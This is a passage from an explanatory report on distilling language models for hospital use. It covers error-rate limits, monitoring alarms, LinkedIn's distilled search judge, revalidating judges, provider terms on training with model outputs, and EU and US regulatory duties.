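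Preference leakage makes the fifth step necessary, but coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are unrelated. According to *The distillation panic*, in the newsletter Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. If a provider will not disclose a judge's history, the hospital should treat the judge's relation to the other models as unknown and rely on clinicians' grades.

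In the sixth step, a student that made no dangerous errors on 600 gold cases would just meet a limit of 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. One dangerous error would raise the upper bound to about 0.8%, and the student would fail. After choosing between versions, the hospital should also test the chosen version on fresh cases. Pawelek picked the best of three sets of instructions using 50 applications, on which its AUC was 0.127 higher than the existing system's. On 100 new applications, it was only 0.027 higher. This step should also include the tests for hidden traits described earlier.

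Monitoring also needs an alarm level. Suppose clinicians correct every draft before a patient sees it, and the hospital expects 0.5% of drafts to contain a dangerous error. If a second clinician grades 100 random drafts a week as they were before correction, four weeks should produce about two such errors. An alarm set at six errors would go off in less than 2% of four-week periods if the true rate were 0.5%, and in about 80% if it rose to 2%. A single lethal error should trigger an investigation even if the total is below six.

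### When the judge is itself distilled

A large judge may be too expensive for continuous monitoring, so a developer may want to distil it too. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn distilled a judge to grade its search results. Product experts wrote the rules and graded a few hundred examples from 0 to 4. OpenAI's o3 then applied the same rules, and the team investigated disagreements.

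Over four rounds of changes, the weighted kappa between o3 and the experts on searches for people rose from 0.67 to 0.77. The first round corrected the experts' labels and raised kappa to 0.71. The judge had often found evidence in long documents that people had overlooked, and experts confirmed the corrections. But reviewing only disagreements can inflate agreement, because errors that the judge and the experts share remain uncorrected. A hospital that corrects its labels this way should also recheck a random sample of cases where everyone agreed, then test the judge on new drafts.

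LinkedIn next trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 312,000 examples that o3 had graded. The table gives weighted kappas.

| Comparison | People search | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| o3 with experts | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distilled judge with experts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The distilled judge cost about 1/92 as much to run, and its agreement was only 0.04 lower. Le and colleagues also measured separately how well it recognised good and poor results. An early version had an F1 score of 0.86 on good results but only 0.61 on poor ones. Further training raised these to 0.91 and 0.85. A hospital should likewise check separately that a distilled judge still recognises dangerous drafts.

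LinkedIn then distilled the judge again into a model small enough to rank live search results. That model had a kappa of 0.767 with the 8-billion-parameter judge, but Le and colleagues don't report its agreement with people, which can't be inferred from that kappa. If a small judge gives the same yes-or-no verdict as a larger one on 90% of drafts, and the larger one agrees with clinicians on 90%, the small judge could agree with clinicians on anywhere from 80% to 100%.

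In two live trials, the smallest model cut poor results by 29% and 51%, as measured by the judge it had learned from. The number of daily users also rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. This is evidence of improvement that depends less on the judge, although it doesn't measure relevance directly.

The case for continuous grading is stronger. During one fault, the share of poor results rose by 40% in a week, while the ratio of jobs users dismissed to jobs they applied for barely changed. A hospital that waited for complaints could miss a similar decline, since few patients would recognise a wrong dose.

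Even a small change in a judge's verdicts can let through many more dangerous drafts. Suppose the hospital's distilled judge gives the same verdict as the original on 97% of the 10,000 drafts. If 100 of the 300 changed verdicts pass dangerous drafts that the original rejected, the new judge catches 500 of the 800 dangerous drafts (62.5%) instead of 600 (75%). The number of dangerous drafts that reach the student then rises by half, from 200 to 300.

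The hospital should therefore revalidate the judge whenever its model, prompt, rubric or compression changes. It needs to:

- measure sensitivity and specificity again on drafts from the current student, with separate figures for rare conditions and enough labels to be useful
- reset any score threshold and replace the error rates used to correct the results
- check whether the new judge is related to the teacher or student
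- grade the same drafts with the old and new judges, so that a change in the judge doesn't look like a change in the student.

Clinicians should also review training drafts that the old judge passed and the new one rejects. A change of rules needs the same care, because Le and colleagues found that it can look like a drop in search quality. They now number each version of the rules. Because a provider can update a commercial judge without renaming it, the hospital should regularly run the judge on a fixed set of labelled drafts and investigate any change in its verdicts.

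### Permission to use a teacher's outputs

A hospital that pays for access to a model may still be barred from training on its answers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its models or their outputs to train models intended to replace its own models or services. The ban covers scoring, ranking and filtering as well as writing the training text, so it can apply to both judges and teachers. Customers may use the models for evaluation but may not later use the results to train a substitute.

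The policy does not define "substitute," so it is unclear whether the term covers a small model that writes discharge advice. Such a model is far narrower than ChatGPT, but OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. The policy allows exceptions under a customer's contract, so a hospital should get written permission for its specific use before it collects any data.

On the day the policy took effect, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes how the company uses model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement to prevent others from extracting its models' capabilities. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains the main safety concern, that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also recognises that developers may authorise distillation for specialised fields such as the life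 sciences. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that some providers, including OpenAI, have offered customers distillation tools.

Breaking such terms is a breach of contract, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate about Chinese companies' use of American models. The provider can also close the customer's account. If the hospital uses the same provider's model as its judge, it could then lose both its teacher and its monitoring. An open-weight teacher that runs on the hospital's own servers avoids this risk, but its licence may also set conditions on training with its outputs.

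Permission to train doesn't make the outputs suitable for patients. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and the customer is responsible for complying with health law. Its usage policies also prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

### What regulators require

**European Union.** Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards'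 *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, and work on those standards continues.

The listed fields include emergency patient triage. Medical devices that need approval from an outside body belong to the second group. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient is likely to count as a medical device, while software that only rewords a clinician's instructions may not. The postponement doesn't suspend EU medical device law, which already applies. Most of these duties don't apply to cars because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

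The Act places most of the duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name. A hospital that distils its own student could therefore be the provider as well as the user. The duties in the 2024 text correspond closely to the audit records:

| Duty of the provider | Audit steps that supply evidence |
|---|---|
| Manage the quality of training and test data, including its origin, labelling and suitability for the people affected | 1 to 4 |
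| Keep technical documentation and automatic logs | 1 to 7 |
| Test the system and state its accuracy in the instructions for use | 6 |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it and override it | 7 |
| Manage risks, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents | 3 to 7 |

The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of dangerous errors or a minimum kappa for a judge, so the hospital has to justify its own limits.

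**United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided the clinicians can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations directly to patients, so removing the clinician from the process could change a product's legal status.

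The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, keep the two separate, explain how they established the correct answers, and report results for relevant patient groups. It also covers monitoring after release. FDA guidance isn't legally binding. The agency revises it, so a developer should check for the current version before applying for approval.

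Under separate FDA guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, how it will test them and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For a distilled model, the plan could cover retraining the student on new records. If the tests in the plan depend on a judge, the manufacturer should specify the judge's version and how it will revalidate a replacement, since changing the test method may require a new application.
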